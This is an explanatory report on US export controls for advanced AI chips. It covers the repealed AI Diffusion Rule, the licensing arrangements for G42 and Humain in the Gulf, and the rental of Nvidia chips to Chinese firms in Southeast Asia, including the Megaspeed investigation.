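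Suppose Larch already has 28,000 chips in Malaysia and a customer there wants 10,000 more. For 38,000 chips to make up only 7 per cent of its total, Larch would have to own about 543,000. It would therefore have to install another 133,000 outside Malaysia, more than 13 for each one it added there.

Without the approval, Larch would have needed a licence, and its chips would have counted towards Malaysia's cap of about 49,900, along with those of every other buyer without an approval. A Malaysian company with a national approval could have had about 270,000 H100s in Malaysia by the end of 2026, nearly ten times Larch's limit, but only if its government had reached an arrangement with Washington. Larch could apparently have applied for a national approval in Malaysia too, but it would have had to hand over its customer list there.

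The location shares would thus have done more to keep American companies' computing power in the United States and allied countries than to limit computing power in any one middle-group country. They would also have let a fast-growing company expand abroad in proportion to its growth at home, whereas the country caps were fixed until the end of 2027.

### Renting and model weights

A developer in Beijing that wanted to rent some of Larch's Malaysian chips would have faced few restrictions. Larch could not transfer the chips themselves to the developer or serve Chinese military or intelligence bodies. The only general limit on how other Chinese customers could use rented chips applied to very large training runs and was based on a new control on model weights.

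The EAR can treat model weights as technology because they are information, so BIS could control their movement even though it regarded renting out chips as a service. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) sets the initial threshold for control at 10^26 training operations. Sending the weights of a model that reached this threshold to any foreign country would require a licence. BIS exempted companies headquartered in the allied group, provided they kept the weights out of the D:5 countries and Macau and met its security standards, and would presumptively deny applications for anyone else. It did not control published weights, or those of unpublished models less capable than the best published ones. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled chips.

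BIS therefore created a red flag for cloud companies. It applied when a customer headquartered outside the allied group, such as an Indian, Swiss or Chinese developer, rented computing power to help train a model above the threshold. BIS reasoned that the digital weights would probably leave the country where the customer had trained them. If they left without a licence, the cloud company would have aided a violation. The company therefore had to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Holders of universal and national approvals needed BIS's permission to do any such training for these customers.

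The threshold was too high to affect most rentals. At 16-bit precision, 10,000 H100s running at full speed for three months perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, so a Chinese developer could have rented that cluster for that long without reaching the threshold. The rule also expressly let approved companies rent out chips for inference (running finished models) and for fine-tuning a controlled model with up to a quarter of its original training operations. BIS said it would restrict inference abroad only if it also restricted inference on computing power in the United States.

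Any fixed threshold of training operations also loosens over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The control loosened further whenever someone released a better open model, because it exempted models weaker than the best published ones. The weight control was therefore a weak limit on Chinese access to rented compute. It was better suited to keeping the largest training runs, and the models they produced, in allied countries.

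### The case for the rule and the objections

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep those training runs in allied countries while still spreading American AI, and would counter serious circumvention of the existing controls. In the preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Federal Register, 2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. BIS also argued that companies would benefit from a predictable schedule of limits covering three years.

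Unlike customer checks, quantity limits work even when nobody knows who the customer is, which makes them valuable against smugglers who can produce convincing paperwork. The headquarters test fails if a Chinese company buys through a Singaporean shell company without the seller finding out. A national cap still limits how many chips all the shell companies in the country can obtain, even if none of them are identified.

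The cap also made the rule unpopular because it applied to everyone, whether or not they were under suspicion. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), several prominent American technology companies complained publicly that the rule impeded American business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies supported it. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes a similar division in the first days after publication, when some industry leaders predicted harm to America's competitive position and others praised the limits on what adversaries could get.

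*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports considerable pushback from US allies and the American AI industry. The caps limited how much companies that make or deploy chips could sell, even to customers who were not suspected of wrongdoing. Governments in the middle group objected to how the rule treated them. Poland, a NATO member, had the same cap as countries with no US alliance, and a government could raise its cap only by negotiating with Washington.

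The strength of the commercial objection depends, as it did for the earlier controls, on how easily buyers could switch to Chinese chips. The low-volume exception and the company approvals also let honest buyers obtain more chips than the caps alone suggest. The diplomatic objection is harder to answer because, although BIS could have moved friendly countries into the allied group without abandoning the caps, the regulation gave no criteria for how a country could qualify.

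### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*) and promised a simpler replacement. Its other complaints included diplomatic strain with partners relegated to "second-tier" status (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The same day, BIS issued its policy statement on training AI models for Chinese companies. The administration was also pursuing agreements with individual governments, beginning with large data-centre projects in the Gulf.

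The announcement did not repeal the rule, so the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still included the security guidelines for approved data centres in August 2026. The announcement also left exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied, a question BIS answered in May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether BIS should have submitted the announcement to Congress as a rule. GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, it held that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress.

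Commerce sent a draft replacement to other agencies in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which cites Reuters. The draft would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a newer and faster model than the H100, and required inspections for larger orders. Like the Diffusion Rule, it set stricter terms for larger clusters, but it would have required operators of 200,000 or more chips in one country to invest in American AI infrastructure.

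BIS finally repealed the Diffusion Rule in its interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as acknowledging in that document that the old rule "has never been enforced". The caps never constrained any country, so there is no record of how they would have affected smuggling or sales.

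The repeal ended the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps, the location shares, the control on model weights and the red flag that depended on that control. The headquarters test survived because BIS had adopted it in 2023 and the Diffusion Rule had only moved it. The October 2024 scheme for data centres came from a separate rule, so the repeal alone would leave it in place and remove only the universal and national approvals that BIS had added in 2025.

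BIS also still exempts smaller quantities based on aggregate TPP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half the old low-volume allowance and predicts that more companies will exceed it. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the old one counted the chips a buyer received in a year, whoever used them, while the new one counts only the computing power a data centre provides to restricted companies. A data centre with no such customers can now buy any number of H100s without reaching the threshold.

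Licensing by destination also continues on a smaller scale. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences for about 40 countries before the November rule. BIS has now added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all previously in the middle group.

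## Data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Diffusion Rule would have let governments win larger chip quotas by giving assurances to the US government. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia made their own agreements with the Trump administration after BIS stopped enforcing the rule. BIS then licensed chip sales to one state-backed company in each country, and in July 2026 it let a short list of buyers in the UAE receive chips without a licence.

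### Why the Gulf already needed licences

In October 2023, BIS extended its chip licence requirement to country groups D:1 and D:4, which it lists over national-security and missile-technology concerns. The added countries include the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, according to *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. From late 2023 until July 2026, an exporter needed BIS's permission to send H100s to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, whoever owned it, but not to most buyers in Malaysia.

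American officials feared that the Middle East could become a route to China, according to a 2024 report in ThePrint, an Indian news site. A Gulf buyer could resell chips or rent them to Chinese customers. BIS had treated such rental as a service since 2009. Officials also worried about Chinese suppliers, above all the equipment maker Huawei, because a company that supplies a data centre's network may be able to see what passes through it. Huawei has run a cloud business in Saudi Arabia since September 2023.

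### G42 and the agreement with Microsoft

Most of the concern was about G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that the Emirati state backs as its national AI champion. G42 had long-standing ties to China. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said G42 would phase out Chinese hardware, and early in 2024 its investment fund sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

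In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies backed the deal with a binding assurance agreement, developed in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. They did not publish it, but Microsoft and press reports described its main terms. G42 would remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Customer checks would establish who was using Microsoft's technology, and Chinese companies could not use it to train AI models. If G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts.

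On paper, Microsoft's agreement with G42 was stricter than the customer-identification rule that BIS had proposed three months earlier, which barred nobody by default. But Microsoft was responsible for enforcing it, and Microsoft had just bought a stake in G42 and stood to gain from its growth. The agreement covered Microsoft's technology, and it is not clear that it would also cover chips that G42 later bought directly from Nvidia. The US government's main means of controlling G42's use of those chips was the export licence.

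G42's commitments did not bind other Emirati investors. G42 divested from Huawei, but the state funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China, according to June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

### The 2025 agreements and licences

On 15 May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its planned size as 5 gigawatts, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre that a G42-led consortium would build with American partners. The first phase, Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The project is part of the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework between the two governments.

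The number of chips a gigawatt can power depends on the model. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, expects to run about 6,000 of Nvidia's current chips on 14 megawatts and about 21,000 of the next generation on 70 megawatts. At those ratios, 1 gigawatt would power between 300,000 and 430,000 chips, and the full campus at least 1.5 million. The agreement reportedly let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20 per cent for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

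Saudi Arabia's arrangement began as a commercial deal. During President Trump's visit to Riyadh in the same month, Nvidia announced plans to supply hundreds of thousands of chips over five years to Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The two governments concluded their memorandum on AI about six months later.

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so either licence alone exceeded the 790 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country over three years, before any increase for assurances. But 35,000 chips were only about a third of G42's reported share for a single year.

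Commerce described the conditions as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about those requirements and would monitor compliance. It is unclear from these statements whether either company must refuse Chinese customers or give Washington a customer list, as the 2024 scheme for pre-approved data centres would have required. People outside the two governments and the companies therefore have little basis for judging the safeguards.

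### The UAE's list of approved buyers

The UAE's position improved again in July 2026, after it helped the United States in the war with Iran. BIS's final rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country from group D:4 to group A:5, which contains the closest US export-control partners. That change would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted sales in which the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved entities.

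This is an unusual design. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* that BIS moved the country into the trusted group but kept the old group's licence requirement. The UAE belongs to none of the four international regimes through which supplier countries coordinate their export controls. BIS trusted particular organisations rather than the country's export-control system as a whole.

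| Buyer | Position under the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed, no expiry date |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed, no expiry date |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
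| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list |

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips an approved company may receive, and the list itself contains no terms on customer screening.

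Whether the list restricted G42's own tenants depended on the meaning of "end user". All end users had to be approved, which might seem to exclude a Chinese company renting time on the chips. But if a cloud customer receives a service and not an item, the end user is G42, and its customers do not need approval under the list. BIS did not address this question in the rule. It did state that approval "does not overcome" the separate restrictions on particular uses and users in part 744 of the EAR, a condition that became much more important four months later.

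Saudi Arabia has no equivalent list. Park contrasts the UAE's standing status with Humain's licence, which BIS can revoke for a specific product or user. She attributes the difference partly to defence ties, since the UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a designation it shares only with India. Compliance may also have been a factor, as BIS stations an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling networks. Park found it unclear whether Humain had a similar arrangement.

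### What changed in November 2026

BIS's rule on remote access kept the licence requirement for the UAE and the exception for approved entities. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the exception applies only to transactions involving certain pre-approved entities. It also reports that the rule removed the authorisation for data centres as validated end users, so a company in Abu Dhabi that wants standing permission now has to get onto the UAE list.

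The rule also created a worldwide licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. BIS put this requirement in part 744, which approval under the July rule does not override. So G42 can still receive chips without a licence, but it appears to need one to rent out large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer.

Suppose G42 buys 10,000 H100s. No licence is necessary because G42 is on the list. It then rents 500 of them to a developer based in Shenzhen. This gives the developer about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the developer doubles its order to 1,000 chips, it has about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold. G42 then needs a licence because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within the UAE. A supplier that knows about the rental also needs a licence for its next shipment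 to G42. An American company in Abu Dhabi would be in the same position, since WilmerHale found no exception in the control for American-operated data centres.

The rule confirmed the existing licence requirement for Saudi Arabia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restored the requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and Saudi Arabia is in D:4. BIS exempted American-headquartered buyers from the new licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries, but the exemption does not cover the older groups, including D:4. An American cloud company therefore seems to face a stricter import rule in Saudi Arabia than in Malaysia, even though BIS singled out Malaysia for its diversion risk.

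### What has arrived

Far fewer chips have reached the Gulf than the announcements suggested. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said that the first batch under the 2025 agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the presidents' ceremony. Microsoft had already brought chips into the country under its own licences. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE as expected to operate in 2026. That is a fifth of the first phase and 4 per cent of the planned campus.

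Humain is further behind. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes an agreement, announced on 22 October, for about 27,000 chips. About 6,000 are due to be installed from the fourth quarter of 2026, and the other 21,000 from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. Most of the later chips are for an American customer that the companies did not name. The agreement's 84 megawatts is less than 3 per cent of the roughly 3 gigawatts of capacity that Humain still plans to have by 2030.

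The war does not seem to have stopped construction. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in September that work on the Abu Dhabi campus had continued, with measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting, and that Humain considered its programme on schedule.

### The demand that G42 become American

G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. BIS did not define the phrase. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control specialists said they had never seen such language and did not understand how it fitted into a national-security framework.

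The condition could mean registering a company in an American state or selling a majority stake to an American owner. G42 has held exploratory talks about a majority sale, according to a Bloomberg report that EnterpriseAM cites. G42 could also put only the most sensitive parts of its business under American control, with a separate board. G42 replied publicly that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all applicable requirements.

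Registration alone would do little for security, because the same managers in Abu Dhabi could still choose the customers. American ownership would make the parent company directly answerable to American courts. It would also damage one of G42's main products, "sovereign AI", which lets governments in the Middle East and Africa use G42's computing power while keeping legal control of their data. American law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status without restructuring.

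### The objections and the replies

The oldest objection to the Gulf deals is the risk of diversion, meaning that chips, or time on them, will end up with Chinese users. Park notes that both countries' links to China have drawn attention in Congress. The defenders' best evidence is G42's break with Huawei and the presence of an American control officer. G42 also wants hundreds of thousands more chips, which gives it a strong reason not to be caught allowing diversion. These are reasons to expect G42 to behave well, but they are not a record of its behaviour. BIS cited no audit of G42's customers in the July rule, and until November nothing in the published rules required G42 to turn away a Chinese company renting compute for ordinary commercial purposes. The November control closes much of that gap if G42's checks can identify a customer's ultimate parent.

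A second worry is that Washington gave away its leverage. Buyers licensed for a fixed number of chips must return for each new order, whereas those on the July list can receive unlimited deliveries. The April deadline seems to address this only in part. EnterpriseAM suggests that it gives Washington a checkpoint in case technology leaks to China, or a bargaining tool in a relationship that includes a $1.4 trillion Emirati investment pledge. But the government agencies and the eight American companies have no deadline. The UAE has leverage too, since its investors hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and G42's shareholders include Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, both of which have influence in Washington.

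Others object to moving so much computing power offshore. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company with a universal approval could have put no more than 7 per cent of its strictly controlled computing power in the UAE, and the July rule does not replace that limit. BIS answered that the arrangement would not compromise the building of data centres in the United States. Core42 is expanding in the United States, to 60 megawatts at a site in New York and with a 20-megawatt lease in Minneapolis, though this is small beside a 5-gigawatt campus. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the sales as "compute diplomacy" and counts the regulatory precedent among the benefits to the United States. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the institute, argues that Gulf data centres extend America's reach to regions that its domestic ones cannot serve.

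The war has strengthened the case against concentrating chips in the Gulf. Strikes in March 2026 hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. Soliman replies that Ukraine has kept building under bombardment. That shows construction can continue, but not that a large share of the world's best chips would be as safe in Abu Dhabi as in Texas.

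An Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million transaction. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. BIS cited military cooperation as a reason for the approvals, and Commerce approved the same number of chips for Humain and G42 on the same day, so the stake is not needed to explain the size of G42's licence. The purchase could still have influenced the better terms that the UAE received in July. The published rule gives only BIS's stated reasons, so it does not show whether this happened. The Democrats promised to investigate if they won Congress. They won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, three months before G42's approval expires.

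## Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia needed export licences and agreements with Washington to get their chips. In Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, most buyers could import the same chips without a licence until November 2026, and many of them rented the chips to Chinese companies. In a November 2026 article on the Greek news site Enikos, James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, attributes the huge scale of data-centre building in the region to Chinese demand.

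American politicians often discuss these rentals together with chip smuggling, and some companies face questions about both. Sending a controlled chip to China without a licence is illegal, but a rented chip stays in Johor or Jakarta, and the companies involved thought renting it out was lawful.

### Four arrangements

Journalists have described four arrangements in some detail.

| Chinese user | Company running the chips | Site | Scale | Stage |
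|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, based in Singapore | Malaysia | About 36,000 chips, costing more than $2.5 billion | Planned in March 2026, in doubt by late November |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | An Indonesian company | Indonesia | About 2,300 chips in 32 racks | In use by late 2025 |
| Alibaba | Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit | A data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL | Unclear, but Megaspeed bought nearly $2 billion of chips in all | Reported in November 2026 |
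| Tencent | Bitdeer, a Singaporean company | The A201 data centre in southern Malaysia | Hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers | Due to open in 2027 |

The ByteDance plan was the largest. In March 2026 Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that ByteDance and Aolani would install about 500 of Nvidia's Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Each system is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, linked so closely that they work much like one machine. ByteDance wanted the computing power for AI research outside China and to meet growing demand from its customers worldwide.

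The B200 chips in these racks each have more than twice the TPP of an H100, so the cluster would exceed 1.1 billion TPP, well over the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year cap of 790 million for an entire country. The cluster would also have slightly more chips than the 35,000 the Commerce Department licensed for G42, but Aolani was buying for a country where chips did not generally need a licence.

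According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani would formally own and run the cluster, and Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, would supply it. Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, so it was planning to grow about 25-fold, mostly for one customer. Banks had agreed to finance at least part of the project, but it was not clear who would pay. This matters legally because a cloud company that buys chips to its tenant's order and with its tenant's money looks more like a purchasing agent than a landlord. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

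INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health care, rents on a much smaller scale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the supply chain that the *Wall Street Journal* uncovered. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres in California, and they ended up with an Indonesian company that rents them to INF Tech. INF Tech never took delivery of the chips, and lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

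Bitdeer's A201 data centre is not yet open. *Nvidia row*, a November 2026 *New York Times* investigation by Swanson, Krolik and Mozur, called the arrangement "legal and profitable" and described the customer as a Chinese technology giant. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule* names the customer as Tencent, citing a source who spoke to the *Times*.

Fortune (2025) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They reportedly planned to train AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models back to China. The Malaysian government said it was checking the reports. If the reports are accurate, a rule covering only network access would not apply to this method.

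### Why the parties thought it lawful

The legal argument separated the sale of the chips from their rental. An exporter could send Blackwell chips to Malaysia or Indonesia without a licence if it did not know they were destined for a restricted company. Aolani and Bitdeer are both based in Singapore, so they appeared to pass the headquarters test. BIS had treated such rentals as a service outside the EAR since 2009. Nvidia relied on the same distinction, and said that ByteDance could lawfully use the Malaysian cluster as long as the cluster's builders complied with the export controls.

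The weak point was the link between the chip purchase and the rental. The New York Times' October 2025 investigation *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* noted that serving Chinese customers remotely is not necessarily illegal, but can be if a data centre does so on behalf of a Chinese company. A developer that rents eight chips for a week is plainly a customer, but one that signs up for an entire cluster before anyone has ordered the chips is harder to distinguish from the real buyer. BIS had not said publicly where it drew the line between the two.

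In November 2026 BIS said its 2023 rule had always covered chips bought to serve restricted companies. On that reading, some of these sales needed licences. The companies can reply that they relied on BIS's 2023 statements, which suggested otherwise.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company registered in Singapore, split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Alice Huang founded the company, Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

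The *New York Times* used trade records to trace Megaspeed's purchases and found that a Malaysian subsidiary had quickly acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. At the Aolani cluster's price per chip, that would buy about 29,000 B200s, although Megaspeed's actual mix of chips may have been different. Most of the products came from the American branch of a Chinese company that the United States had already sanctioned for supplying technology to the Chinese military. Megaspeed put the chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. According to a later *New York Times* report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), Speedmatrix ran chips at the YTL site on Alibaba's behalf.

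Megaspeed's arrangement resembles the other three, except that investigators suspect some of its servers went on to China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* says the October 2025 investigation concerns an allegation that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of chips into China. That goes further than the *New York Times* account, in which Megaspeed sent the chips to Malaysia and Indonesia. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

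The fullest official account is *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. It says that police and customs officers opened an inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations.

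Investigators needed records from other countries. The ministry complains that Supermicro, an American server maker, gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Department of Justice and the FBI since September 2025 produced little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence in connection with the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

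The American inquiry began in 2024, according to a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on 17 November 2026. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later told senators that Nvidia's general counsel had done this after some inspections of shipments were blocked. BIS officials also checked Megaspeed's site in June. The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix nevertheless kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia said it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

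On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. The reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), was the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The rule does not state that any diversion took place. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

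Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips. BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and nearly all of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already brings advanced chips under the EAR wherever they are made. That seems right for the most advanced chips, so the omission mainly affects less powerful ones. The listing also put pressure on Megaspeed's landlords. On 3 December, Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that DayOne, a large data centre operator, had stopped dealing with Speedmatrix.

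Bloomberg's report of 28 November raises the most serious question, which is whether Megaspeed sent Nvidia chips to China. It found that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. That would mean someone imported them illegally, but her link to the building does not prove that the chips came through Megaspeed. Five days later Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He accepted that others had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China. By early December neither the American nor the Singaporean government had publicly established that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

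Higher prices in China create a motive for smuggling. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* says that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, a newer Blackwell model, cost about $600,000 on the international market, while one reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. A company that has lawfully imported racks into Malaysia could therefore make more than $2 million by diverting one to China.

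### How much computing power Chinese companies use abroad

The available estimates measure Nvidia's sales, not the number of chips in use. The best-known figure comes from a report of 13 May 2026 by Culper Research, a short-seller. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the report in a letter to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Culper alleged that China still drove more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026, through smuggling and Southeast Asian intermediaries. The figure does not separate rented chips from smuggled ones, and Culper had a financial interest in a high number because short-sellers profit when a company's share price falls.

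Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months to 26 July 2026, or 7 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Subtracting this from Culper's 20 per cent does not give the hidden share, because the two figures cover different periods and Culper counted only computing revenue. Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary had $104 billion of revenue in 2025, up 72 per cent from the year before. That figure is an even less useful measure, because it includes some of Nvidia's sales in Taiwan and China as well as chips for customers with no Chinese connection.

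The documented deals give a rough minimum for the number of chips involved. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, the one it was considering in Indonesia and INF Tech's chips add up to about 45,000, but only INF Tech's 2,300 were reportedly running. If Megaspeed's nearly $2 billion bought the equivalent of 29,000 B200s, and all of them served Chinese customers, the documented total in use by late 2025 would be about 31,000. If few did, it would be a few thousand. The true number is probably higher, because these are only the deals that reporters found. *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a *Financial Times* article reprinted by CNA, describes renting as common among Chinese groups and says that China's leading AI laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia chips to develop their flagship models.

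The high prices inside China suggest that rented and smuggled chips together have not met Chinese demand. These prices do not show how much computing power Chinese companies have abroad.

### What BIS did without a new rule

Before November 2026, BIS tried to limit the trade by explaining what existing rules covered. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, it warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that chips would train a model for a restricted company and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also warned Americans that they might need a licence to support the training in other ways, such as by working on it under contract.

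For the rule to apply, Aivres, which supplied the Indonesian company renting chips to INF Tech, would have had to know that the company would train models for INF Tech and that those models would help the Chinese military or its weapons programmes. INF Tech is a start-up working on finance and health care, which gives a supplier little reason to suspect that. Alibaba is a harder case, because Thairath Online describes it as under US security scrutiny. The EAR define knowledge broadly, so a supplier that had read about American officials' suspicions might struggle to plead ignorance.

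The statement also covered only training, so it did not apply to running finished models, which is part of ByteDance's plan to meet demand from customers around the world. The statement does not seem to have deterred the largest deals, since ByteDance's plan became public ten months later.

BIS issued the second document, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), on 31 May. It concerned who buys the chips, and confirmed that the headquarters test had applied since November 2023, even after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, which had incorporated the test.

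This left a problem for data centres that had bought chips in the meantime, assuming the test had lapsed. The EAR prohibit people from dealing in goods that they know someone has exported illegally, so even maintaining such servers could violate them. BIS therefore said that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips.

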